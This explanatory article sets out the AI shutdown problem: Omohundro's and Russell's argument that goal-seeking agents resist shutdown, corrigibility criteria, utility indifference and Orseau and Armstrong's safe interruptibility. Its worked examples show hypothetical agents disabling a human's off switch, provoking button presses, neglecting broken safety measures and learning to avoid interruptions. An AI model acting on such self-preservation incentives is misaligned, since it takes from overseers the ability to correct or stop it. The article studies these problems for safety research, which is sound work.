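# Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game: two formal versions of the AI shutdown problem

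## The worry that an agent would resist being switched off

The shutdown problem is how to build a capable artificial agent that shuts down when people ask it to, neither prevents nor causes the request, and otherwise does its task well. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. The problem arises when an agent can work out what its off switch does and influence whether people use it. A thermostat or an ordinary chess program can't do this, so people can stop it by cutting the power.

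In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The debate over whether that would work stayed largely informal until the mid-2010s. In 2016, two results gave it a mathematical form. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms ignore interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that a robot uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Both results respond to an older argument that requires little mathematics.

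### Why a goal is enough

The best-known version is about a chess robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a robot built only to play good chess will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take precautions. An unplugged robot plays no more chess, so by the only measure the robot has, a future in which somebody unplugs it is a very poor one. Spelled out, the argument runs:

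1. The agent takes whichever available action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Once off, the agent can do nothing more for the goal, so the goal is less likely to come about.
3. The agent can foresee this.
4. Some available action makes shutdown less likely, and costs the goal less than the agent expects to lose by leaving the switch alone.
5. So the agent takes an action of that kind.

A machine could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it may need to keep running to achieve its purpose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summed up this argument with the slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that a machine's wish to preserve itself follows from having any purpose at all, and is neither innate nor put there by people.

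A common objection is that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to want to survive. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* lists rebuttals Russell had heard from colleagues, including the advice to leave out "human" goals like self-preservation. Russell replies that a coffee robot has reason to avoid death only because dying would stop it from providing the coffee. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls audience members telling him that he was anthropomorphizing, or that his reasoning covered only systems that had evolved. He answers that it covers anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies and insect hives. Omohundro and Russell seem clearly right here, because their argument doesn't assume a survival instinct.

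The premises are more open to doubt. *No coffee if dead*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, restricts the argument to agents with enough "big-picture awareness" to foresee that their own shutdown would mean no coffee. A program that plans only over chess positions has no such awareness. Premise 4 also limits the argument, since an agent that cannot influence its operators or its hardware may foresee shutdown but cannot prevent it.

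The argument also assumes that the agent has only one goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot becomes dangerous because nothing in its simple objective counts against killing the person trying to unplug it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying on can serve one of them while damaging the rest. Without assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one weighs, it does not follow that the agent will try to stay on. He added that using the argument in debates about human extinction requires still stronger premises, because a catastrophe would set back a great many of the goals an agent might have.

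Thorstad is right that the argument establishes only that an agent has *a* reason to avoid shutdown, which other reasons can outweigh. But Omohundro had allowed for this. He called such tendencies "drives" because they are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and he named "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, to which the reasoning does not apply. The real disagreement is about how reliably designers can counteract the drive to avoid shutdown, which depends on what counteracting it would require.

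### Four criteria for a correctable agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to say what designers should be aiming for. (The colleagues were Eliezer Yudkowsky and the same Stuart Armstrong who later worked with Orseau.) They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they listed four things that this involves at a minimum:

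1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Only the first of these concerns what the agent does when someone tries to switch it off. The others cover ways an agent could obey every press of the button and still escape control. It could persuade its operators not to press the button, leave a broken wire in the shutdown mechanism unrepaired, or hand its work to a successor that has no button.

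Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of keeping the original goal and adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour, which they compared to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended still gains if they fail to notice, and a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues argued that nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search were certain to fail.

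They were just as doubtful about making the agent uncertain of its own goal. Suppose an agent must maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans but does not yet know what satisfies them. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. It resists because it has no doubt about the rule by which it judges success, which is the part its programmers got wrong. The objection matters for later work because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their answer on a robot's uncertainty about human preferences.

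### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues tested a more promising idea on the smallest case they could construct, an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest expected number. In this literature, an agent "wanting" or "preferring" something usually means no more than that.

In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, N, for the normal task and another, S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function, U, under which the agent shuts down on command, has no incentive to prevent or cause the button press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues N.

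The obvious combination applies N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Its weakness is that the agent's behavior depends on how the rewards under N and S compare. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the agent runs on and 0 if it shuts down, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone is worth 5. If the agent can block the button by giving up 1, blocking is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If the designers overcorrect and make shutdown worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and provoking a certain press is worth 20, so the agent provokes one. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures are general. The agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if the reward for shutdown is too small, and to cause one if it is too large. They considered the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately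 do harm to make its operators press it.

Utility indifference sets the exchange rate so that the agent expects the same whether or not somebody presses. Armstrong had the idea in 2010, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted it to agents whose utility functions can change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, where *a* is the agent's first action and E stands for an expected value, the definition is:

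- U = N, if nobody presses the button
- U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it
- f(a) = E[N, given no press, after a] − E[S, given a press, after a]

The term f(a) is the value the agent would have expected from continuing to run minus the value it expects from shutting down. For the plan in the example, f = 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 if nobody presses it and 0 + 10 = 10 if somebody does. Blocking the button loses 1 and is therefore worth 9, so the agent no longer gains by blocking it. Provoking a press also loses 1 and is worth 9, because the formula recomputes f for each first action. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent's last move cannot change f, so the agent chooses that move by S alone and shuts down.

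Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any amount of N to change the probability of a press. In a longer task, the designers would have to update the term after every action and observation, because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than before.

The same arithmetic removes any reason for the agent to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that halts the machines on a shutdown command takes a little longer to write, so the project is worth 9.9 with it and 10 without it. Suppose also that S assigns −1000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running and 0 to a clean one. For the unsafe software, the compensating term is 10 − (−1000) = 1010, which cancels the penalty and leaves 10 whether or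 not anybody presses the button. The safe software leaves 9.9, so the agent writes the unsafe software, and would do so at any size of penalty.

Before the press, an indifferent agent behaves exactly as an agent pursuing N would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. If the button drew a little electricity that the task could use, the agent would disconnect it, without intending to resist anyone. The agent therefore fails the criteria of repairing safety measures and preserving correctability, although it doesn't fight the press. Soares and colleagues thought this failure was close to the core of the method, because maintaining a button takes resources, and an agent that acts exactly as if it were maximizing N won't use any for that purpose.

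Soares and colleagues also found a stranger defect. Let N be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. An agent that builds a small arm to press its own button on tails expects 10, because the formula counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place the coin lands heads in all of them. So the agent builds the arm. They suggested that a different way of handling conditional probabilities might fix this. They also reported that Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

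Later work treated the false belief as something designers might want. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguished three aims: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate its probability, making the agent behave as if some event could never happen, and switching it from one reward function to another without its acting in anticipation of the change. None of these makes the agent value its switch, which was part of the original hope. The entry *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, lists wanting to preserve the switch alongside wanting neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues judged that the approach yields indifference at best, and set out to find a positive incentive instead.

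### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent in the button model knows the probability of every outcome from the start. Many artificial agents instead have to learn what their actions lead to, and Orseau and Armstrong's result is about those agents. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

Russell's coffee robot can illustrate the terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as standing in the corridor with an empty cup. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that might be 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that determines the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The *discount* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later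 rewards. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

*Value* is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state or an action. Russell distinguishes it from reward with the example of a person smelling a rose in a garden. Smelling the rose is a reward, but the value of being in the garden depends on everything still to come, and differs enormously between somebody about to marry and somebody about to start a long prison sentence.

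A learner does not know these values at first and has to estimate them from experience. This requires *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best in order to find out what they are worth. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

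The instrumental argument can be worked out numerically in these terms. In a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell said that it is trivial to construct an MDP in which only coffee brings reward and the best solution includes disabling a human who has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off. Suppose delivery takes three steps and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, with a reward on the first step counting in full. A certain delivery is then worth 0.9² = 0.81. If a person has an even chance of stopping the robot, the expected value is half that, 0.405. If the robot can first spend one step disabling the person's control, the coffee arrives on the fourth step and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the best policy is to disable the control first.

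If the chance of a stop is only one in twenty, the direct trip is worth about 0.77 and the robot leaves the control alone. The two routes are worth the same when the chance is one in ten. Russell's "however small" therefore holds when the robot loses no reward by disabling the person. Otherwise, as in premise 4, the expected loss from shutdown has to be greater than the reward lost by preventing it.

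### Two questions about the same switch

In that calculation, the resistance follows from a complete description of the task. A learning robot has no such description, only a record of what happened when it tried things, including the times people stopped it. An off switch can therefore cause two separate problems, and the two results from 2016 each address one.

Interruptions can distort what an agent learns. Suppose operators stop the coffee robot on half of its trips down the main corridor because visitors are passing. The corridor then looks half as rewarding in the robot's data as it really is, and a robot that doesn't account for the interruptions may settle on a long detour. It would have learned to avoid interruptions without knowing about the switch or the people who use it. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they led somewhere rewarding. To address this problem, Orseau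 and Armstrong sought an agent that learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their paper, it contrasted the new method with utility indifference, an earlier method meant to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals. The new method was meant to make agents indifferent to people overriding their policies, the way they act from day to day.

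Omohundro and Russell worry that an agent that understands its off switch might have a reason to disable it. An agent that can predict the effect of pressing the switch may act against it even if nobody has ever used it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this worry with their uncertain robot, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later worked out general conditions under which an agent will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the switch.

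Both questions are about avoiding shutdown, and the same robot could raise both, but they call for different remedies. Designers could stop every interruption from affecting what the corridor robot learns, so that it goes back to the short route. But if the robot can also plan and foresee that a press tomorrow means no coffee, this remedy doesn't change the calculation with 0.729 and 0.405.

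## What it means to be safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how interruptions distort learning. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers set the reward at 1 for a box carried in and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time. When rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, and the robot earns nothing for the trip.

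In the task the designers wrote down, going out is the better job, 1 against 0.6. Once the rescues count as part of the task, a trip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the robot does better to stay inside and sort. (These are rewards per job. If a trip took two time steps, one to go out and one to carry the box back, it would average 0.5 per step even in dry weather, and the robot would have reason to stay in before anyone interrupted it.)

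Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers got the reward function right. The person who runs out into the rain wants to keep the robot dry, and doing so doesn't change how much a carried box is worth. A robot that learns from these interruptions to stay indoors has therefore learned something false about its task.

The error can also make an agent depend on interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but will not be there afterwards, so the car should not learn to rely on that help.

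### Why not delete the rainy days?

The obvious remedy is to discard every record that contains an interruption. This would work in the warehouse because the rain is unrelated to how well the robot is doing. The dry trips that remain all give a reward of 1, which is the correct figure.

People usually interrupt a machine because something is going badly, though, so the surviving records make its behavior look better than it was. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note, constructs such a case. Action *b* is worth 1/2 and action *a* is worth 1/3, because *a* sometimes leads to a poor state (all figures omit a common discount). Suppose operators interrupt the agent whenever it reaches that state and delete the whole episode. The remaining data contain only the good outcomes of *a*, so *a* appears to be worth 2/3. The learner switches to *a* and ends up in the poor state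 more often than before. The bias persists even if the operators occasionally fail to interrupt.

### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong kept the data unchanged and redefined an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. In the distorted version of the warehouse, the rescue is part of the environment, something that happens to robots outdoors, like rain. Under their proposal, the robot temporarily follows a rule that the designers chose, then returns to its own. The learner processes this as if the robot had decided to act differently.

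For the warehouse, this means that an operator sends a signal and the robot drives itself back in, rather than being picked up. A rainy trip is then recorded as "outside, turned back, reward 0" and a dry one as "outside, carried a box, reward 1". Half the trips still end without a box, but the reward for carrying a box is always 1, so a learner can in principle value that action separately from turning back. Orseau and Armstrong claimed only that this solves half of the problem. The other half depends on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms don't keep the values of the two actions separate.

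They explicitly decided against modifying what the agent observes, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) does modify it. When somebody presses the button, the agent's internal state separates from the robot's real state, so operators can move the robot while the internal state still records its old position.

Langlois and Everitt later generalised the change of policy. They distinguish the *virtual policy*, which the agent has chosen, from the *empirical policy*, which describes the actions its body carries out. The two may differ for reasons such as a human override, a damaged actuator, a rule that forbids certain actions, or errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheaper hardware.

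### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, which Orseau and Armstrong write as ⟨I, θ, πINT⟩:

- I is the initiation function. It takes the history so far, meaning all the agent's past actions and observations, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should begin. It might return 1 when the robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when a signal arrives from an operator's remote control.
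- θₜ is an upper bound, also between 0 and 1, on the probability of interruption at time step t. The actual probability is θₜ × I.
- πINT is the interruption policy, the rule that the agent follows in the meantime. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop all motion.

Together they form an operator, INTθ, which turns the agent's own policy π (its *base policy*) into an interruptible one. For an action *a* after a history *h*:

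INTθ(π)(a | h) = θₜ·I(h)·πINT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Suppose it is raining and the operator has sent the signal, so I = 1. The robot's own policy is to carry the box, the interruption policy is to turn back, and θ is 0.9. The robot turns back with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. Without a signal, I = 0 and the robot follows its own policy.

The draw is independent at every time step, so a longer interruption is less likely to hold throughout. If the drive back indoors takes ten steps, the override holds for all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At θ = 0.99, the probability is about 0.90.

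Orseau and Armstrong note that θ and I give the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy *once* somebody has pressed the button, not the probability of a press. In the warehouse example, θ is therefore not the one-half probability of rain. The weather and the operators' habits belong to the environment, and the robot observes them as part of its history, while θ and I are parts of the robot that its designers set. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the framework to several agents learning at once, uses a simplified version in which I is 1 while the button is pushed and 0 when it is released.

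An odd consequence is that a robot with θ = 0.9 is designed to ignore each press with probability 0.1.

### One robot, three policies

The definition of safe interruptibility depends on distinguishing three policies. If each warehouse job is one time step and the discount factor is 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per job has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

1. The *optimal policy* for the task as designed is to go out every time. If nobody interrupts, it is worth 10.
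2. The *interrupted optimal policy* is the same policy with the operator INTθ applied. The robot sets out every time, and the override turns it back when it rains. With θ at 1, this is worth 5.
3. The *int-optimal policy* is the base policy that earns the most given that interruptions will come. Here it is to stay inside and sort, which is worth 6 with or without the override, because nobody interrupts the robot indoors.

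The int-optimal policy depends on θ, the reliability of the override. The average reward for a trip is 1 − θ/2, which exceeds the 0.6 for staying in only when θ is below 0.8. The robot therefore goes out if θ is below 0.8 and stays in if it is higher.

A reinforcement learner is normally meant to find the int-optimal policy, because no other base policy collects more reward under the actual conditions. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged that this seems desirable but rejected it because the int-optimal policy keeps the robot indoors. They wanted the robot to go out every time and turn back on command, even though it then earns 5 instead of 6.

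Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how long the interruptions will last. If operators supervise the robot only while it is learning, or expect to put a roof over the yard, a robot that has learned the true value of carrying boxes is worth the temporary loss. If the rain and the interruptions never stop, the owners would be better off, by their own reward function, with a robot that stays inside and sorts.

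### The definition

To make exact the idea of an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, Orseau and Armstrong compared two values. Let the agent act and learn while operators interrupt it, so that its history contains all the effects of the interruptions. Pause at time t and imagine that the interruptions stop for good. From this point on, the best possible policy would have some value, V*ₜ, and the agent's own base policy would have some value, Vπₜ. The gap between them measures how much worse the agent has learned to act than it could. There are two versions of the requirement, both of which must hold with probability 1 in every environment under consideration:

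- Strong: V*ₜ − Vπₜ → 0 as t → ∞
- Weak: (1/t) × the sum of V*ₖ − Vπₖ for k = 1 to t → 0 as t → ∞

A base policy π is *safely interruptible*, in the strong or the weak sense, if for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πINT there is some sequence θₜ with limit 1 for which the requirement holds.

The order of "every" and "some" matters. Designers can interrupt the agent in any situation and make it do anything during the interruption, even something foolish, but they cannot also require the override to work reliably from the start.

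In the warehouse, a robot that has learned to go out has a gap of 10 − 10 = 0. For a robot that has settled on sorting, the gap stays at 10 − 6 = 4, so it fails even the weak requirement. Since θ must eventually pass 0.8, the int-optimal policy ends up indoors and is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong proved with another small example that int-optimal policies are not safely interruptible in general.

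Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* as standards for agents that learn in almost arbitrary environments. Suppose the gap is 4 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. It never settles at 0, so the strong requirement fails. But by step 1,024 the gap has been 4 only eleven times, so its average is 44/1,024, or about 0.04. This average tends toward 0, so the weak requirement holds. An agent that meets only the weak requirement can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps with mistakes shrinks toward 0. Orseau and Armstrong kept the weak version because some agents have to explore forever and cannot meet the strong one. Lattimore and Hutter found the weak version somewhat arbitrary, since one could instead demand far fewer serious errors.

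The comparison starts both policies from the agent's actual history because, outside well-behaved textbook tasks, an agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. If the agent were compared with one that had never erred, it would fail forever because of one early accident. Under this comparison, a robot that drives off the loading dock and wrecks itself has a gap of 0 from then on, since no policy could earn anything from there. The definition therefore does not guarantee that the robot will avoid harm while it learns. It also sets no deadline for closing the gap.

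Safe interruptibility also does not cover the moments just after an override ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose navigation policy keeps a running memory of its observations. During an override, this memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the policy did not choose, and the drones were more likely to collide after regaining control. The best of three redesigned memories cut these collisions by 74 percent compared with the standard one. Conrad and colleagues note that work on safe interruptibility examines the policy an agent learns when it is interrupted during training, but not interruptions of a trained agent in use.

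### Why θ starts below 1 and tends to 1

If operators turn the robot back every time it steps outside, whatever the weather, and θ is 1 from the start, the robot never carries a box. Its data would then contain no evidence that carrying a box gives a reward of 1, and no learning algorithm could make up for that. An override that always works in some situation can therefore prevent the agent from learning what is best there.

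So θ has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly. Suppose the robot goes uninterrupted with probability 1/n on its n-th trip. The expected number of uninterrupted trips is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 7.5 after a thousand trips and about 14.4 after a million, and grows without limit. The robot therefore never stops collecting evidence about carrying boxes. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected total never exceeds about 1.64, and at some point the evidence stops for good. θ tends to 1 in both cases, but the robot keeps learning only under the slower schedule. This is why the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist.

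θ must approach 1 so that operators can eventually rely on their interruptions. If θ could stay at 0, no interruption would ever take effect, and any competent learner would count as safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the same two reasons for the shape of the sequence: agents that are constantly interrupted cannot converge on the optimal policy, and agents should eventually respond to interruptions. The drawback of this compromise is that the override is least dependable early in training, when the agent knows least.

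### The policy that passes trivially

An agent that already has the optimal policy is safely interruptible, in the strong sense, for every initiation function, every interruption policy and every θ (Theorem 7). The base policy is the optimal policy, so the gap is V*ₜ − V*ₜ = 0 at every step, however interruptions have changed the history. θ could even be 1 from the start, because the agent has no learning left for interruptions to distort.

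The theorem suggests training a robot without interruptions until it has found the optimal policy, and only then installing the override. Orseau and Armstrong pointed out that this avoids the real difficulty, which is handling an agent that keeps learning in a changing environment while people interrupt it. Whether such an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning algorithm. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, is safely interruptible only after it is modified.

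### Properties that are easily confused with it

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes safe interruptibility as the requirement that, if you interrupt an agent, it does not learn to avoid future interruptions. This is separate from whether the agent obeys a stop command. The operator INTθ handles obedience, and designers can apply it to any policy. The robot that has settled on sorting boxes will follow the interruption policy whenever the override takes effect, but it fails the definition because it spends the rest of its time where nobody has cause to interrupt it.

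Safe interruptibility is closer to indifference, and in the warehouse example both lead the robot to make the same choice. A designer using utility indifference would give the robot a reward of 1 for every trip cut short by rain, as compensation for the box it could not deliver. A trip is then worth 1 in any weather, so the robot goes out. A safely interruptible robot also goes out, but without compensation, because it values a trip as though the override did not exist. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the compensated kind of agent indifferent and the other kind ignorant, but notes that Armstrong had shown the two to be equivalent in a certain sense. Utility indifference requires designers to alter the reward function, whereas Orseau and Armstrong left it unchanged. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that they set out to define a corrigible policy rather than a corrigible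 reward function.

Finally, a safely interruptible agent has no incentive to keep its button working. An agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again gains nothing from a working override. If the receiver for the stop signal broke, the warehouse robot would repair it only if doing so brought in more boxes. A safely interruptible agent therefore fails Soares and colleagues' criterion on repairing safety measures, as a utility-indifferent agent does.

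## Which learning algorithms ignore interruptions

Q-learning and Sarsa are two of the simplest algorithms in reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with one number for every pair of a state and an action, which is its current estimate of what that action is worth in that state. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry toward a new target. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives the reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. The update rules are:

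- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves, and γ is the discount. The two rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest entry for *s′*, whatever the agent goes on to do there. Sarsa uses the entry for *a′*, the action that the agent actually takes next. (The name abbreviates "state, action, reward, state, action".)

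Under Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption replaces the agent's next action with one that the designers chose. In Sarsa's rule, this forced action becomes *a′* and changes the estimated value of the step before it. Q-learning's rule does not use the next action taken, so the forced action cannot affect that estimate. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of the policy that the agent follows, including the interruptions.

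*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a textbook example. An agent crosses a grid from the south-west corner to the south-east corner, with a cliff along the southern edge, and sometimes takes a random step. The Q-learning agent walks close to the edge and falls off more often during training. The Sarsa agent keeps its distance because its estimates account for the random steps. If the cliff is replaced with a zone where operators interrupt the agent, Sarsa avoids the zone while Q-learning doesn't.

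In the cliff example, the agents take fewer random steps over time, so their best routes become equivalent and the difference eventually disappears. With interruptions, the difference can persist because θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises toward 1.

### Two states, one of them interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong base two of their proofs on an example with two states and a discount of 0.5. In state s1, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* gives 1 and takes the agent to s2. In s2, *a* gives 1 and *b* gives 0. Operators interrupt the agent only in s2, where an interruption forces it to take *b*.

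Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in s1 and always taking *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now let θ be 0.5. An agent that starts in s1 and always tries to take *a* still gets 1 on the first step. On the second step it is in s2 and gets 1 only half the time, which is worth 0.25 after discounting. Wherever the agent goes from s2, the later steps would add only 0.5 even if each gave the maximum reward of 1. The total therefore cannot exceed 1.75, and it is actually lower because later interruptions also reduce the reward. Staying in s1 is now the better choice.

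This proves Theorem 8, that the int-optimal policy (the one that earns the most given that interruptions will come) is not safely interruptible in general. Once θ reaches 0.5, the int-optimal policy always takes *b* in s1. The agent never enters s2, so nobody interrupts it, and its policy is worth 1.8 at every step, although a policy worth 2 was available. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak requirement. A different sequence for θ wouldn't help, since every permitted sequence tends to 1 and eventually passes 0.5.

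A single update shows which algorithm ends up with this policy. Suppose both tables already contain the correct values for s2 without interruptions, which are 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for *a* and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for *b*. The agent takes *a* in s1, receives 1 and arrives in s2, where an interruption forces it to take *b*. The two algorithms compute different targets for the step it has just taken:

- Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
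- Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

If half of the visits to s2 end this way, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. If nearly all of them do, the average is close to 1.5, and it falls further if the lower estimate for s1 feeds back into the estimates for s2. In the long run, the entries for s1 are:

| | *a*: go to s2 | *b*: stay in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa, as θ approaches 1 | at most 1.5 | 1.8 |

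Q-learning's entry for *b* is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, the value of taking *b* once and then switching to the best policy. Q-learning therefore goes to s2 whenever it is free to choose, while Sarsa stays in s1, where nobody interrupts it.

### Why Q-learning is safely interruptible

Theorem 14 extends the result for Q-learning from this example to a whole class of environments. It holds under these conditions:

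1. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rewards are bounded.
2. For each pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … qualifies. The rates are then large enough in total to correct any initial error, but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.
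3. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
4. The agent's own random exploration fades away, so that in the end it picks the action with the highest estimate.
5. θ tends to 1 in every state.

The proof starts by noting that an interruption changes which action the agent takes but not what that action leads to. Taking *b* in s2 gives 0 whether the agent chose *b* or the override forced it. Since Q-learning's target also doesn't depend on the next action taken, the expected target for any state and action is the same with and without interruptions.

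The next step is a standard result about Q-learning. Updating every entry with its expected target multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. In the two-state example, if the table starts at zero, the largest error falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and the entry for *a* in s1 takes the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75 as it approaches 2. Q-learning's actual updates are noisy and change one entry at a time, but under the first three conditions they converge to the same values with probability 1.

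The agent eventually learns the correct values for the uninterrupted task and, because its exploration fades, acts on them. The gap between its own policy and the best one therefore tends to 0, so Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, because interruptions interfere with exploration. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate. They show that the following schedule works, where n is the number of visits to a state and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1:

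- ε = c/√n
- θ = 1 − c′/√n

To try a particular action at random on the n-th visit, the agent must avoid being interrupted and then pick that action. The first has a probability of at least c′/√n, and the second has a probability of c/√n divided by the number of actions. Their product falls no faster than 1/n, which is slow enough that the agent never stops trying the action, just as the warehouse robot never stopped making uninterrupted trips.

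Exploration is very slow in the worst case, where operators try to interrupt the agent on every visit. With two actions and both constants set to 1, the agent will have tried a given action at random an average of about 3.7 times after a thousand visits and 7.2 times after a million. The override works with probability 0.9 on the hundredth visit and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth. Designers can make it reliable sooner by choosing a smaller c′. With c′ = 0.01, it works with probability at least 0.99 from the first visit, but the worst-case number of random trials falls a hundredfold.

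Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule based on the total number of time steps t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. It is simpler to run because it doesn't require counting visits to each state, but with c′ = 1 the override would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps.

The theorem also depends on how operators interrupt the agent. If a person carries the warehouse robot indoors, the rescue is again part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to stay inside. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, likewise notes that off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible if the interruption overrides the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place.

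In an informal experiment, Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1.0 units to the right. With interruptions, Q-learning's average position shifted left from −0.07 to −0.16, and Sarsa's from −0.06 to −0.12. Möhn drew almost no conclusions, because the numbers had changed a lot between runs in an earlier version of the experiment. Even a reliable shift wouldn't contradict Theorem 14, because the experiment cut episodes short instead of switching to another policy, and didn't use the schedules for ε and θ.

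### Why Sarsa fails, and how to fix it

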